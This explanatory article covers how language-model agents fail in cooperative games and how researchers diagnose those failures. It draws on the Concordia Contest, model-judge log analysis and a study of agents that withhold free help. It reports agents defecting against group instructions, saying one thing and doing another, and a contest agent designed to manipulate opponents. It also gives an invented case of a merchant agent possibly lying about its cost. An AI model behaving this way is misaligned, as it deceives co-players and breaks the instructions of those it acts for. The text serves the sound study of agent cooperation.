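# How language-model agents fail in cooperative games, and how to diagnose the failures

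## The games, the agents and what counts as failure

A cooperative social game is one in which several players, who can often talk to each other, can gain by acting together. Economists and psychologists have used such games for decades to study how people share a fishery, pay for a common project or keep a bargain. Researchers now use the same games to test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Companies are beginning to let these programs act for people in situations where one party's choice changes what the others get. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mentions budget allocation, shared computing capacity and negotiations over common resources.

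The results so far are uneven. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 competition called the Concordia Contest. It attributes many of the weak performances to agents losing track of their goals, acting selfishly or behaving inconsistently. Any of these three problems can produce the same bad score, and sometimes the cause is something else.

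### From text to move

A language model takes in text and returns text. A developer turns it into a player by adding code that describes the state of the game, stores what has happened and extracts a move from the model's reply. This code and the prompts it assembles are the scaffold. The model and scaffold together are the agent. The other participants are its co-players, whether they are models, scripts or people.

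Huynh and colleagues used one of the simplest arrangements. Six players each started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. Every round, a program sent each player a prompt with the rules, a full record of every player's payments and a request for the next payment. The program read the payment from the final line of the model's reply and added the new payments to the record for the next prompt. The prompt did not show the running total, so before the last round an agent had to add up 54 numbers to find it.

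Games with more talk need more machinery. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, is the best documented example, and Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, describe how it works. The agent has a long-term memory, a store of sentences recording what it has observed. Before a move, parts of the scaffold called components search that store and use the model to write short statements from what they find: who the character is, what it plans, what has just happened. The scaffold joins these statements into one prompt and adds a question about what the character does next. In symbols, the action at time t is a draw

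a_t ~ p( · | f(z_t) ),

where z_t is the set of component statements, f is the code that joins them and p is the model's probability distribution over replies. Since the action is a draw, the same agent in the same position can move differently on two occasions.

The reply is a plain sentence, such as "Alex makes breakfast". A second model, the game master, works out what happens next, updates quantities such as each player's money, and sends each player a description of what that player could have noticed. It can also reject a move, such as a payment larger than the player's funds. In the simulation behind *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which also runs on Concordia, agents instead choose their actions from multiple-choice options.

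This matters for diagnosis because a move can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's motives. A memory search can miss the sentence that states the goal, or a summary can omit a promise from two rounds ago, and the resulting move will look like indifference or bad faith.

### Four games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the customary numbers, and your payoff written first, it looks like this:

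| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you more whatever the other player does. You get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for them, so both defect and earn 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists write this condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this ordering to check the prisoner's dilemmas in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a collection of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for language models. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A social dilemma is a game in which each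 player gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone does, and defection is the choice that favours oneself over the group.

Experimenters often disguise the game, because models have read a lot about the prisoner's dilemma. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the prompt asked agents to choose GREEN or BROWN in each round with their neighbours. Two players who both chose GREEN earned 7 each, a player who chose BROWN against GREEN earned 10 while the neighbour earned nothing, and two who both chose BROWN earned nothing. This dilemma is slightly milder than the one in the table above, because a player whose neighbour picks BROWN loses nothing by choosing GREEN.

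In a public-goods game, n players each hold an endowment e and decide how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally:

payoff_i = e − c_i + (r / n)(c_1 + … + c_n), with 1 < r < n.

With four players, 20 units each and r = 1.6, every unit put in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps its 20 while the others give everything, it ends with 44 and they each end with 24.

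Huynh and colleagues used a variant with a threshold. If the six players contributed a total of 120 units over ten rounds, an average of 20 each, each player kept their remaining units. If they fell short, a catastrophe destroyed all savings with probability p. Meeting the target with equal contributions leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves each with 40(1 − p) on average, so the group should contribute only when p is above one half. At p = 0 every contribution is wasted, which makes the game useful for finding agents that contribute by habit.

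The shared resource adds a stock that regrows. If S is the stock, H the total harvest, g the growth factor and K the most the environment can hold, next month's stock is

S_next = min(K, g(S − H)).

Suppose five players fish a pond that starts at its limit of 100 fish, and the fish they leave each month double by the next. They can take 10 each month indefinitely. If they try to take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when they catch all the remaining fish. Each player has then caught 32 fish, compared with 30 for a player in a group that takes 10 each. After the fourth month, the totals are 32 and 40. A short experiment can therefore score overfishing above sustainable fishing.

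In a pure coordination game, two players each pick one of two options, and both earn something only if their choices match. Neither gains by defecting, so selfishness cannot explain a failure. Cobben and colleagues found that models matched in 85 per cent of such scenarios when the prompt showed the payoffs, against 50 per cent for random choice. When they shuffled the order of the options, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, because some of the apparent coordination had come from both players picking the first option listed. A related game, Bach or Stravinsky, adds a little conflict, since both players want to match but prefer different options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own preferred option in every round, whereas people usually learn to take turns.

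### What repetition changes

A player who meets the same co-player again can reward and punish. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma another follows with probability d, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Cooperating earns R in every round; defecting earns T once and P from then on. Cooperation is the better choice when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

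which is one half with the numbers in the table. When both players know which round is the last, the argument weakens. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a calculating player defects there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) observed agents doing part of this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Two firms each chose an output x and earned x times (15 minus total output). Each firm produces 5 and earns 25 at the Nash equilibrium, and produces 3.75 and earns about 28 at the joint optimum. In one run, the agents began at 5 and gradually reduced their output to 3.75 by round five. As the end of the game approached, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine and to 5.25, its most profitable reply, in the last round.

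Repetition also makes defections harder to interpret. In another test, the researchers forced a co-player to overproduce in round six. The agent raised its output in response, then returned to 3.75 once the co-player cut back. A tally of uncooperative moves would not distinguish this retaliation from greed. Cooperative records are ambiguous too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that a cooperation rate from one payoff table may reflect a stable property of the model, the size of the payoffs or some other strategic rule. For example, two agents that always cooperate produce the same record as two that copy each other's last move, as long as nobody defects.

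### Three failures and one number

In this version of the pond example, each agent's instruction is to maximize the group's total catch over twelve months. The transcript lines that follow are invented.

Goal loss means the agent stops pursuing the goal it was given, even though no one told it to stop. For example, in month seven an agent writes, "The lake party is on Saturday, so I'll take 18 and get back to the guest list."

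Short-term defection means taking an immediate gain at the group's expense, as when an agent reasons, "Ten each would keep the pond full, but 18 puts me ahead this month and the others can hold back."

Inconsistency is a mismatch between an agent's actions and its statements, its plans or the intended behaviour. For example, an agent tells the others it will keep to the agreed catch of 10 each, then catches 18.

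The definitions overlap, since a defector that promised restraint has also been inconsistent, and an investigator may need both words to describe it. The log of catches can't be used to distinguish the three cases, because the entry is 18 in each. It would also be 18 for a fourth agent that reasoned, "The pond can spare 90 of its 100 fish, and 90 divided by five is 18." That agent is trying to serve the group but has misunderstood how the fish population regrows.

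Such errors are common enough to worry about, at least in small models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports an audit of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a game that simulates a race to develop AI. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time and made no mistakes when looking up a one-round payoff. But it reconstructed the current state of the game correctly in only 37.0 per cent of attempts, and calculated an expected payoff correctly in only 16.7 per cent. Larger models should do better, but Huynh and colleagues, who tested five production models in 2026, could not rule out faulty addition as the reason some kept paying after the group had reached its target.

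The behaviour of Qwen3-235B, one of those five, is easy to mislabel as endgame defection. In groups made up of its own copies, it paid 2 units round after round and then, in almost every seat, nothing in the last round, so only 2 per cent of the groups reached the target. A purely self-interested player would have made the last payment unless it expected the others to skip theirs. Suppose a player has paid 18 units and expects the others to pay their final 2, and the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent. If it pays, it keeps 20 units. If it skips, the group misses the target and its remaining 22 units are worth 2.2 on average. Huynh and colleagues also found that the model skipped as often when its payment was needed as when it was not, so its behaviour depended on the round number and not on the pool.

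A good record can be just as uninformative. When the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody, four of the five models still contributed between 18 and 37 of their 40 units.

### Where the intended behaviour is written down

An investigator needs to know what the designer wanted before calling any of this a failure. The evidence is in the prompt's instruction, the game's scoring rule and the scaffold.

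Small differences in the instruction have large effects. Yao and colleagues had agents bid for shares of a resource. With two bidders, x and y, the first earned 2x/(x + y) − x. At the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, split the resource and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 they get the same split and earn 0.9. Against a bid of 0.1, however, a bid of 0.5 earns 1.17 and leaves the low bidder with 0.23, so the choice between the two bids is a prisoner's dilemma. Across this game and the output game, the researchers varied what they told the agents to maximise:

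| What the prompt contained | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Maximise net utility in this round only | Gave best replies and settled at the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximise total net utility over all rounds | Changed their moves slowly, with results that depended on a random opening |
| No statement of how long the game would last | Played unstably, somewhere between short-term and long-term play, with large differences between models |
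| Maximise the total over ten rounds, with an explanation of why low bids help everyone and a plan for reaching them | Lowered their bids together and approached the best joint result |

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that one player's gain need not be another's loss. The last row supports a narrower conclusion, because its prompt included a section headed "Your Strategy" that told agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents that did so were following directions, and the experiment cannot show that they would have found the strategy unaided. The study also relied mainly on one model, Gemini Pro, did not report how many times each prompt was run, and changed several things between prompts.

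Huynh and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, starting with a prompt that never stated the player's goal, though it used words such as "disaster" and hinted twice at an equal split. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones made little difference to most models. The researchers then added an opening that described a paid experiment in which "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, the average payment by Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and that by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Grok 4.20's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7. The researchers tried only one phrasing and did not test a group-minded goal, so the drop may come from giving the models any goal or from giving them a selfish one.

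A benchmark can score agents on a goal that their instructions don't give them. Cobben and colleagues scored models mainly by the share of choices that maximised the players' combined payoff, and secondarily by the share that fitted a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two measures reward opposite choices. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.98 there on the first measure and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.02; the second measure would reverse their ranking. In the sample scenario, the player is a defence minister facing a rival state, and building autonomous weapons while the rival holds back is described as "my best outcome". The minister is not told to maximise the two countries' joint welfare. A model that chooses to build therefore fails the benchmark without disobeying its instructions, although the benchmark's standard is a reasonable one for safety.

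The scaffold is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it shapes an agent's behavior without stating an objective. Agents of the kind Vezhnevets and colleagues describe choose actions by answering questions about the situation and the character, ending with "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If the designer has specified a ruthless merchant, a ruthless move is intended behavior. Smith and colleagues used this link between scaffold and intent when they had a model infer each contestant's intended strategy from its code and compare that strategy with the logs.

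The format of a character description can outweigh the effect under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave pairs of agents the same strategic persona in different formats and ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per format. The cooperation rate between two GPT-5.2 agents was 98.2 per cent with a plain format and 23.0 per cent with a descriptive one. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Other changes to the prompt affected GPT-5.2 much less: changing how the game was framed shifted its cooperation rate by at most 19.3 points, and changing how the game's history was presented shifted it by at most 6.2. An investigator who tested only one format could easily mistake the effect of that format for the model's disposition.

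When the three sources conflict, it seems fair to judge the agent by what it could read. A hidden scoring rule can show that the outcome was bad for the group, but not that the agent ignored its task. If the instruction and the character description conflict, the agent will breach one of them whatever it does, so the investigator should fix the prompt and rerun the game before naming a failure. Where none of the sources states a goal, as in the basic prompt of Huynh and colleagues, only moves that serve no plausible goal can safely be called mistakes, such as paying into the pool at zero risk.

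So two agents can defect in the same round of the same game and need different treatment. If an agent was told to serve the group, it failed to follow its instruction, and the cause still has to be found. If it was told to maximise its own payoff, defecting in a single-round game follows the instruction, and a designer who dislikes the result should change the objective. Over ten rounds, however, constant defection can fail to maximise the agent's own payoff. Against a co-player that starts by cooperating and then copies the previous move, an agent that always defects earns 14 points with the payoffs in the table, while one that always cooperates earns 30. An agent told to maximise profit that agrees to a truce and then breaks it may well have followed its designer's instruction, but it still acted inconsistently with what it told its co-player.

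## Running agents through many scenarios: the Concordia Contest

Once investigators know what the designer wanted, they can start running the agent, but a single game is a poor test. An agent that plays it badly may have a general weakness, or may have trouble only with that game's wording, payoffs or partners. The Concordia Contest tested many agents in many games. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, organised it with Google DeepMind and several universities for NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. According to the foundation's short account of the results, *Concordia Contest* (2025), 197 people made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered an agent for the final evaluation. The format came from an earlier contest for agents that learn by trial and error, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024).

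Contestants wrote only the scaffold. Smith and colleagues, who ran the contest and wrote the full report on it, used Gemma 2 9B, a small model Google released in 2024, for every agent. They also capped how many times each agent could call the model at each step. These rules kept teams with more money from buying better play, and they meant that a difference between two agents' scores had to come from their scaffolds or from chance.

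During the development phase, contestants could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios. These were variations on five situations, with different times, places, numbers of players and co-players. Each character also had its own life history, so contestants could not tailor an agent to one character.

| Situation | What the players face | Abilities the organisers expected it to demand |
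|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub coordination | Friends try to meet in the same pub, though they prefer different ones and a pub may close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate a price over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
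| Labour action | Workers strike for higher wages, or keep earning while others strike | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

### Playing with copies and with strangers

The contest tested each submitted agent in two kinds of scenario. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the agent, and the rest were background players written by the organisers. In "visitor" scenarios, the background players were the majority.

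Suppose five friends have to choose between two pubs, and a submitted agent always picks the first one on the list. Four copies of it will meet every time without paying attention to one another. Cobben and colleagues found the same shortcut in their coordination games. If one copy joins four regulars of the other pub, it ends up alone. The visitor test therefore shows whether an agent can notice and adapt to a custom it did not create. The resident test shows whether cooperation among the copies is stable and, when the background player is a defector, whether the majority can withstand it.

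The organisers modelled the background players on familiar patterns of human behaviour. Some were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only with players who did the same. Most were open to cooperation, but some of the final scenarios included players who were not. An investigator needs this variety to detect an agent that concedes to everybody, because it looks cooperative until it meets a player who exploits it.

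A few contestants designed agents around the two tests. Secret AIgent, which came 20th of 26 in the main ranking, tried to detect its own clones so it could cooperate with them. Sherlock, which came 23rd, looked for potential colluders and switched between resident and visitor strategies. A good resident score from such an agent would mostly show that it can recognise copies of itself, which is of little use to someone who wants it to work with strangers.

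### Two definitions of the score

In the main text of their report, Smith and colleagues define the score as the proportion of players in a scenario who follow jointly cooperative strategies, but in the appendix they describe a score based on each agent's individual returns. These returns came from a reward model, based on a language model, that assigned numbers to the outcomes the game master produced. In its announcement for entrants, *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation also promised a ranking by average returns.

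The organisers tried to connect the two definitions by designing scenarios in which an agent does well for itself only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. When a scenario achieves this, either measure can be used.

A player can sometimes gain by defecting. Suppose five workers have a boss who gives in if at least four of them strike. Four strike, and the fifth stays at work, collects the day's wage and also gets the raise. The first definition gives a score of 0.8 whether the submitted agent was a striker or the strikebreaker, but the second gives the strikebreaker the highest score. Smith and colleagues write that defection typically lowered a player's own return, so there may have been exceptions, and the final scenarios gave players chances to exploit one another. The published numbers appear to be individual returns, so a high score does not rule out short-term defection.

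### Scores and rankings

To compare scenarios with different payoffs, Smith and colleagues rescaled every result:

rescaled score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in that scenario. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Averages varied a lot between scenarios. In several they exceeded half of the maximum, and in one they came close to 0.9.

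The theoretical maximum may be out of reach with the co-players at hand, so a score of 0.426 doesn't necessarily mean "less than half as cooperative as possible". If a seller's profit can run from 0 to 6 coins in principle, but a stubborn buyer never lets it exceed 3, even the best possible bargainer scores 0.5. A script that follows the best cooperative policy would show the highest achievable score, but Smith and colleagues describe no such reference player. They also replaced any score of minus infinity with the theoretical minimum, without explaining how such scores arose. If crashed runs caused some of these scores, those runs were averaged in as the worst possible play.

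Comparing submissions with other agents avoids the ceiling problem. The organisers ran a ready-made "rational agent" through the same scenarios as a baseline. After they adjusted for differences between scenarios, only five submissions scored clearly higher than the baseline, and most of the others were either similar or clearly worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 15 submissions above the highest baseline. The two figures are compatible because the rational agent came 16th in the main ranking, but most of the leads over it were too small to distinguish from chance.

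That ranking used Elo ratings, which chess players know. The system raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. On the usual scale, a player rated D points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their encounters. The top entry in the first round, MegaMind, had 1588 points and the rational agent 1477. A gap of 111 points corresponds to winning about 65 per cent of comparisons, a modest return on two months of work by the strongest team.

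The order also depended on how the organisers combined the results. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, was fourth by Elo. It was eighth by one voting rule, Ranked Pairs, and second by another, Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an entry beats head to head. When Smith and colleagues treated each run as a separate election, it dropped to 13th. Its designer, Taehun Cha, had told it to look for common ground with the other players while keeping its own expected profit in mind.

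In the final round, five leading submissions and the rational agent played each other. Taehun_cgcal came first by every ranking method. MegaMind, which had led the first round, came last by Elo, though the voting rules put the rational agent last. MegaMind chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter whoever it was facing. That may have worked better against the first set of co-players than against the finalists, but with so few agents and such close ratings, its fall could also be luck.

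Rankings also affect what people submit. Caspar Oesterheld, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), points out that a player ranked against its own opponents can move up by hurting them, even if this slightly lowers its own score. He would split the entrants into two groups, let each play only against members of the other group, and rank each group separately, so that no agent competes for rank with one it has played. Oesterheld thinks the incentive is weak in simple prisoner's dilemmas, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and stronger in complex games or small fields.

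The final round of the Concordia Contest, with six agents in open-ended games, fits his description of where the trouble should appear, though he does not discuss the contest. At least one contestant, the designer of peace_agent, described the environment as zero-sum and built the agent to manipulate its opponents by repeating their stated actions in altered form. The manipulation was therefore intended, even though it looks uncooperative in the logs.

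### From scores to abilities

Smith and colleagues next asked which demands pulled the scores down. They had tagged the situations with expected abilities before anyone submitted an agent, so they could not choose labels to fit the results. They then fitted a regression that relates an agent's score to the tags. In simplified form, for agent j,

log( m / (1 − m) ) = a + Σ_k (b_k + u_jk) x_k,

where m is the agent's expected score and x_k is 1 if the scenario has tag k and 0 if it does not. The coefficient b_k is the tag's average effect across agents, and u_jk is the amount by which agent j departs from that average. The logarithm on the left keeps every predicted score between 0 and 1. For example, if an agent's expected score is 0.50 without persuasion and the coefficient for persuasion is −0.6, its expected score with persuasion is about 0.35.

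The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The last means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them suitably. Smith and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the contest measured what they intended, since agents struggled more in scenarios that required cooperative skills.

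The coefficients call for caution because the effects of the tags are hard to separate from those of the situations. In the table of situations, persuasion appears everywhere except in haggling, so its coefficient rests largely on a comparison between haggling and everything else. Convention following appears only in the reality show, and coordination, hidden information and social networks appear together only in the pub. If each scenario carried exactly the tags that Smith and colleagues list for its situation, no amount of data could show which of those three made the pub difficult. Running each scenario more often would not help much either, because there would still be only 14 scenarios. A cleaner test of persuasion would compare two versions of the same strike, one in which enough workers have already decided to join and one in which the agent has to persuade them.

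The organisers also used a method called Measurement Layouts to estimate each agent's abilities. They kept the tags that were associated with lower scores and treated them as demands on the agent. They also included the situation and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. The method then finds the ability levels that best explain each agent's pattern of scores. If an agent scores 0.6 in haggling but 0.3 in state formation, which requires persuasion as well as negotiation, its estimated persuasion ability falls. Scores of 0.3 in both would be weaker evidence of a problem with persuasion in particular.

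Smith and colleagues fitted the profiles on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. They measured success by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the mean. Profiles were published only for agents with an R² of at least 0.35. Among these, persuasion was the main ability that set the top agents apart from the rational agent, and the lowest scorers stood out as weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

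The profiles predicted scores about as well as an ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. For some agents, all three did worse than guessing the agent's average score. So the tags contain some information, but the published profiles describe the agents that happened to fit the method. The profiles also only summarize scores, so they don't explain them. An agent with low "persuasion" may have argued badly, forgotten that it was supposed to argue, or argued for something that benefited only itself, and finding out which requires reading what it wrote.

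### What the model judge read

Smith and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that labels or rates transcripts, to analyze the logs, probably because the logs were too long for people to read in full. They say this analysis has four parts but describe only three.

The most useful part for diagnosis is the policy-adherence check, which compares each agent's code with its logged actions. For example, Hyeonggeun Yun based the third-place agent on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The agent gives each available action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the smallest expected loss. If the log contains a reckless offer, something went wrong between the strategy and the logged action. The model may have scored the losses badly, the scaffold may have misread the model's reply, or the game master may have turned a cautious sentence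 into a rash event. If the agent's logged moves are all cautious and it still scores poorly, it carried out its strategy correctly and the strategy is the problem.

For the behavioural summary, the judge writes three to five sentences about how the agent negotiates, including how cooperative it is, how well it adapts and how fast it concedes. For the trait ratings, the judge scores the agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, and gives a short reason for each score.

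Smith and colleagues concluded from this material that agents lost track of their goals, acted selfishly and behaved inconsistently. Low ratings for fairness, empathy and consistency supported this diagnosis. However, the text does not include how many agents got distracted or how often an agent failed the adherence check, so readers cannot tell whether selfishness was more common than confusion. The researchers also do not report how often the judge agreed with human readers.

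Agents with better trait ratings reportedly tended to earn higher returns. This is weaker support for the ratings than it sounds, because the ratings and the returns came from the same logs. When a judge's input includes the end of a negotiation, it may rate the successful party as more consistent and fair because that party got the deal. Cutting each log before the outcome and hiding the score would remove this problem. If the ratings still predicted the returns, they would give the investigator information beyond the outcome itself.

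### The bruised apples

One published example shows how much a model judge's summary can leave unclear. In a haggling scenario, the agent shuqing_bossy plays Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant trying to sell slightly bruised apples to Linnea. Maeve says she paid two coins apiece and would accept one and a half. When Linnea offers one coin, Maeve calls that a bit low and proposes one and a quarter. The judge's summary praised Maeve's adaptability, patience and cooperative intent, "culminating in a pragmatic agreement".

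Taken literally, Maeve was offering to lose half a coin on every apple, and then three quarters of a coin. A merchant whose goal is profit should not do that, so the judge may have missed a goal failure, but the excerpt leaves out facts about the scenario that we would need to tell.

| If the scenario's rules were these | A sale at 1¼ coins, compared with no sale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| She pays 2 coins for each apple she sells and nothing for the rest | ¾ coin worse | A mistake, through goal loss or bad arithmetic |
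| She has already paid 2 coins, and unsold apples are worthless | 1¼ coins better | A sensible sale |
| Her true cost is 1 coin per apple sold, and she made up the figure of 2 | ¼ coin better | A profitable sale and a false statement to the buyer |

Smith and colleagues do not report the payoff formula, Maeve's true cost, or the final price. They did publish the code for the scenarios, so an investigator could look up the scoring rule and the cost the game assigned to Maeve, then check whether that cost was in the prompt when she made each offer. If it was missing, the fault lies with the memory search or the code that assembled the prompt. If it was there, the model offered to sell below cost despite having the number, which points to a problem with its arithmetic or its understanding of the goal.

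The other published summaries are just as favorable, but the judge was describing manners, and a polite agent can still fail at its task. Ivy Mossheart, another fruit merchant, failed to reach a deal, and the judge credited her with strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent. She may have been right to walk away if no price would have suited both sides, but the summary doesn't include enough information to tell. The judge praised Ella, a village elder, for staying diplomatic when others dismissed her, but didn't mention whether she got her alliance.

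### What the contestants saw

Contestants knew firsthand how their agents were meant to behave, whereas the judge had to infer it from code. In a survey after the contest, twenty teams named the limits of the language model as their hardest problem and reported often running into agents that said one thing and did another. This is independent evidence that inconsistency is a real failure, though again there is no count of how often it occurred.

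They also described problems that could be mistaken for agent failures. Agents could read and write only a limited amount of text, and if the opening lines of a prompt are cut off, the goal may be cut too. The organisers changed the evaluation model in the middle of the contest, which disrupted comparisons with earlier results. Some logs were incomplete. Fourteen teams said that a lack of computing power had limited their testing.

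The survey of contestants offers weak evidence that the contest rewarded engineering skill more than knowledge of cooperation. Familiarity with open-source code had a correlation of −0.95 with final rank, where a lower number is a better place, and programming skill had a correlation of −0.81. Knowledge of game theory correlated weakly with worse places, at +0.20, and experience with language models more strongly, at +0.48. But these are self-ratings from at most twenty teams, gathered after the contest, and a correlation as strong as −0.95 is suspicious for a self-rating.

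Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much better on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that contestants had overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, so the low final scores may understate what the model could do. Scores may also have dropped because the final scenarios added some co-players who were not inclined to cooperate, while the development scenarios had only co-players who were. Running the same agents in the final scenarios with the old co-players would show how much of the drop came from the change in co-players.

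The largest difficulty is that every team used the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues often attribute the failures to the model, and they may well be right, since 25 teams with very different ideas ran into similar trouble. But all 25 also shared the scenarios, the game master and the scoring, and these causes can't be separated without testing a second model. Gemma 2 9B was also small even for 2024, so 0.426 is a poor guide to how agents would do with a current model.

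No one seems to have published a rerun of the 14 scenarios with a model from 2025 or 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog, which runs to September 2026, lists no second Concordia Contest. Google DeepMind did update the software in August 2025, as Vezhnevets and Leibo announced in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*.

The contest could be rerun with a stronger model, because the organisers released the code, the scenarios and the contestants' agents. If that model replaced Gemma everywhere at once, the co-players and the game master would improve along with the submitted agents, and a higher score could come from any of them. It would be better to upgrade only the submitted agents first, leaving the co-players and the game master on Gemma.

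## Separating inability from unwillingness to help

A stronger model might score higher in the Concordia scenarios, but the score still wouldn't show whether an agent failed to help a co-player because it didn't know how or because it chose not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these explanations with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. They had software take over either the asking or the giving for each agent, and looked at which change restored the group's output.

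### A game in which help is free

Ten agents, all running the same model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data" or "Department 3 budget", each with a number attached, and every agent starts with a different set. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request and send any number of pieces and submit every task for which it holds all four. Each submitted task earns the agent $10,000 and is replaced by a new one.

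An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, pays nothing and earns nothing. It can also send a false number, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task and leaves the sender's untouched. If x_i,t is the number of tasks agent i submits in round t and r is the revenue per task, then

R_i = r (x_i,1 + … + x_i,20) and W = R_1 + … + R_10,

where R_i is the agent's own revenue and W is the group's. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue, which is W, and to cooperate with the others. Sending a piece can raise W but leaves the sender's R_i unchanged. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction–utility gap: the instruction favours helping, while the individual payoff gives no reason to help or to refuse.

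In this game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player should be indifferent to whether it helps, and a player that follows its instruction should always help. This makes the game good for detecting withholding, which means not giving help that a co-player has requested, whether or not the agent benefits from withholding it.

The formula overstates the agent's indifference because it assumes that the other agents will behave the same way whatever this one does. Over 20 rounds, a selfish agent could hold a piece back until it gets something in return, or give freely to earn goodwill. Bargaining can therefore make sense for an agent that cares only about its own revenue, but it still delays the group's work and so breaches the instruction.

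### What the reference player shows

Unlike Smith and colleagues, Yadav and colleagues report the score of a reference player. This script asks every listed holder for every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits a task as soon as it can. It asks in one round and submits in the next, so each task takes two rounds:

10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles = 200 tasks.

In practice the script averaged 204 tasks. The few extra tasks were possible because information spreads between players. A player that has collected 60 of the 100 pieces has about a one-in-eight chance of already holding all four that a new task needs. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks per run, or 16.9 per cent of the script's total.

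However, agents who take turns probably cannot reach 200 tasks with this policy, because they move in random order within each round. If a holder has already moved when an agent requests a piece, it can't answer until the next round. If it then moves after the agent that asked, the piece arrives too late for that agent's turn. This should happen to about one request in four. When a task needs pieces from four different holders, all of them arrive in time slightly less than half the time, and otherwise the task takes three rounds. The average is about two and a half rounds, which lowers the limit from 200 tasks to about 160.

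The results fit the lower figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, completed between 161 and 165 tasks in every version of the game where agents did their own asking and giving, and no other model exceeded 167. When software sent all the requests each round, Gemini reached 202. Yadav and colleagues say the script followed the same timing as the models, but they also describe it as automating both sides of the exchange, which could remove the delay. Gemini's baseline score was 78.9 per cent of the script's, but it may have been close to perfect play.

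The script's policy is also not the best one available, because the game lets agents send pieces nobody has requested. If all ten agents sent everything to everyone in the first round, each would hold all 100 pieces by the second and could submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, or about 380 in total. No model came near that. How informative a reference score is therefore depends on the policy used to produce it, and the script should face the same delays as the agents.

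### Taking over half of the job

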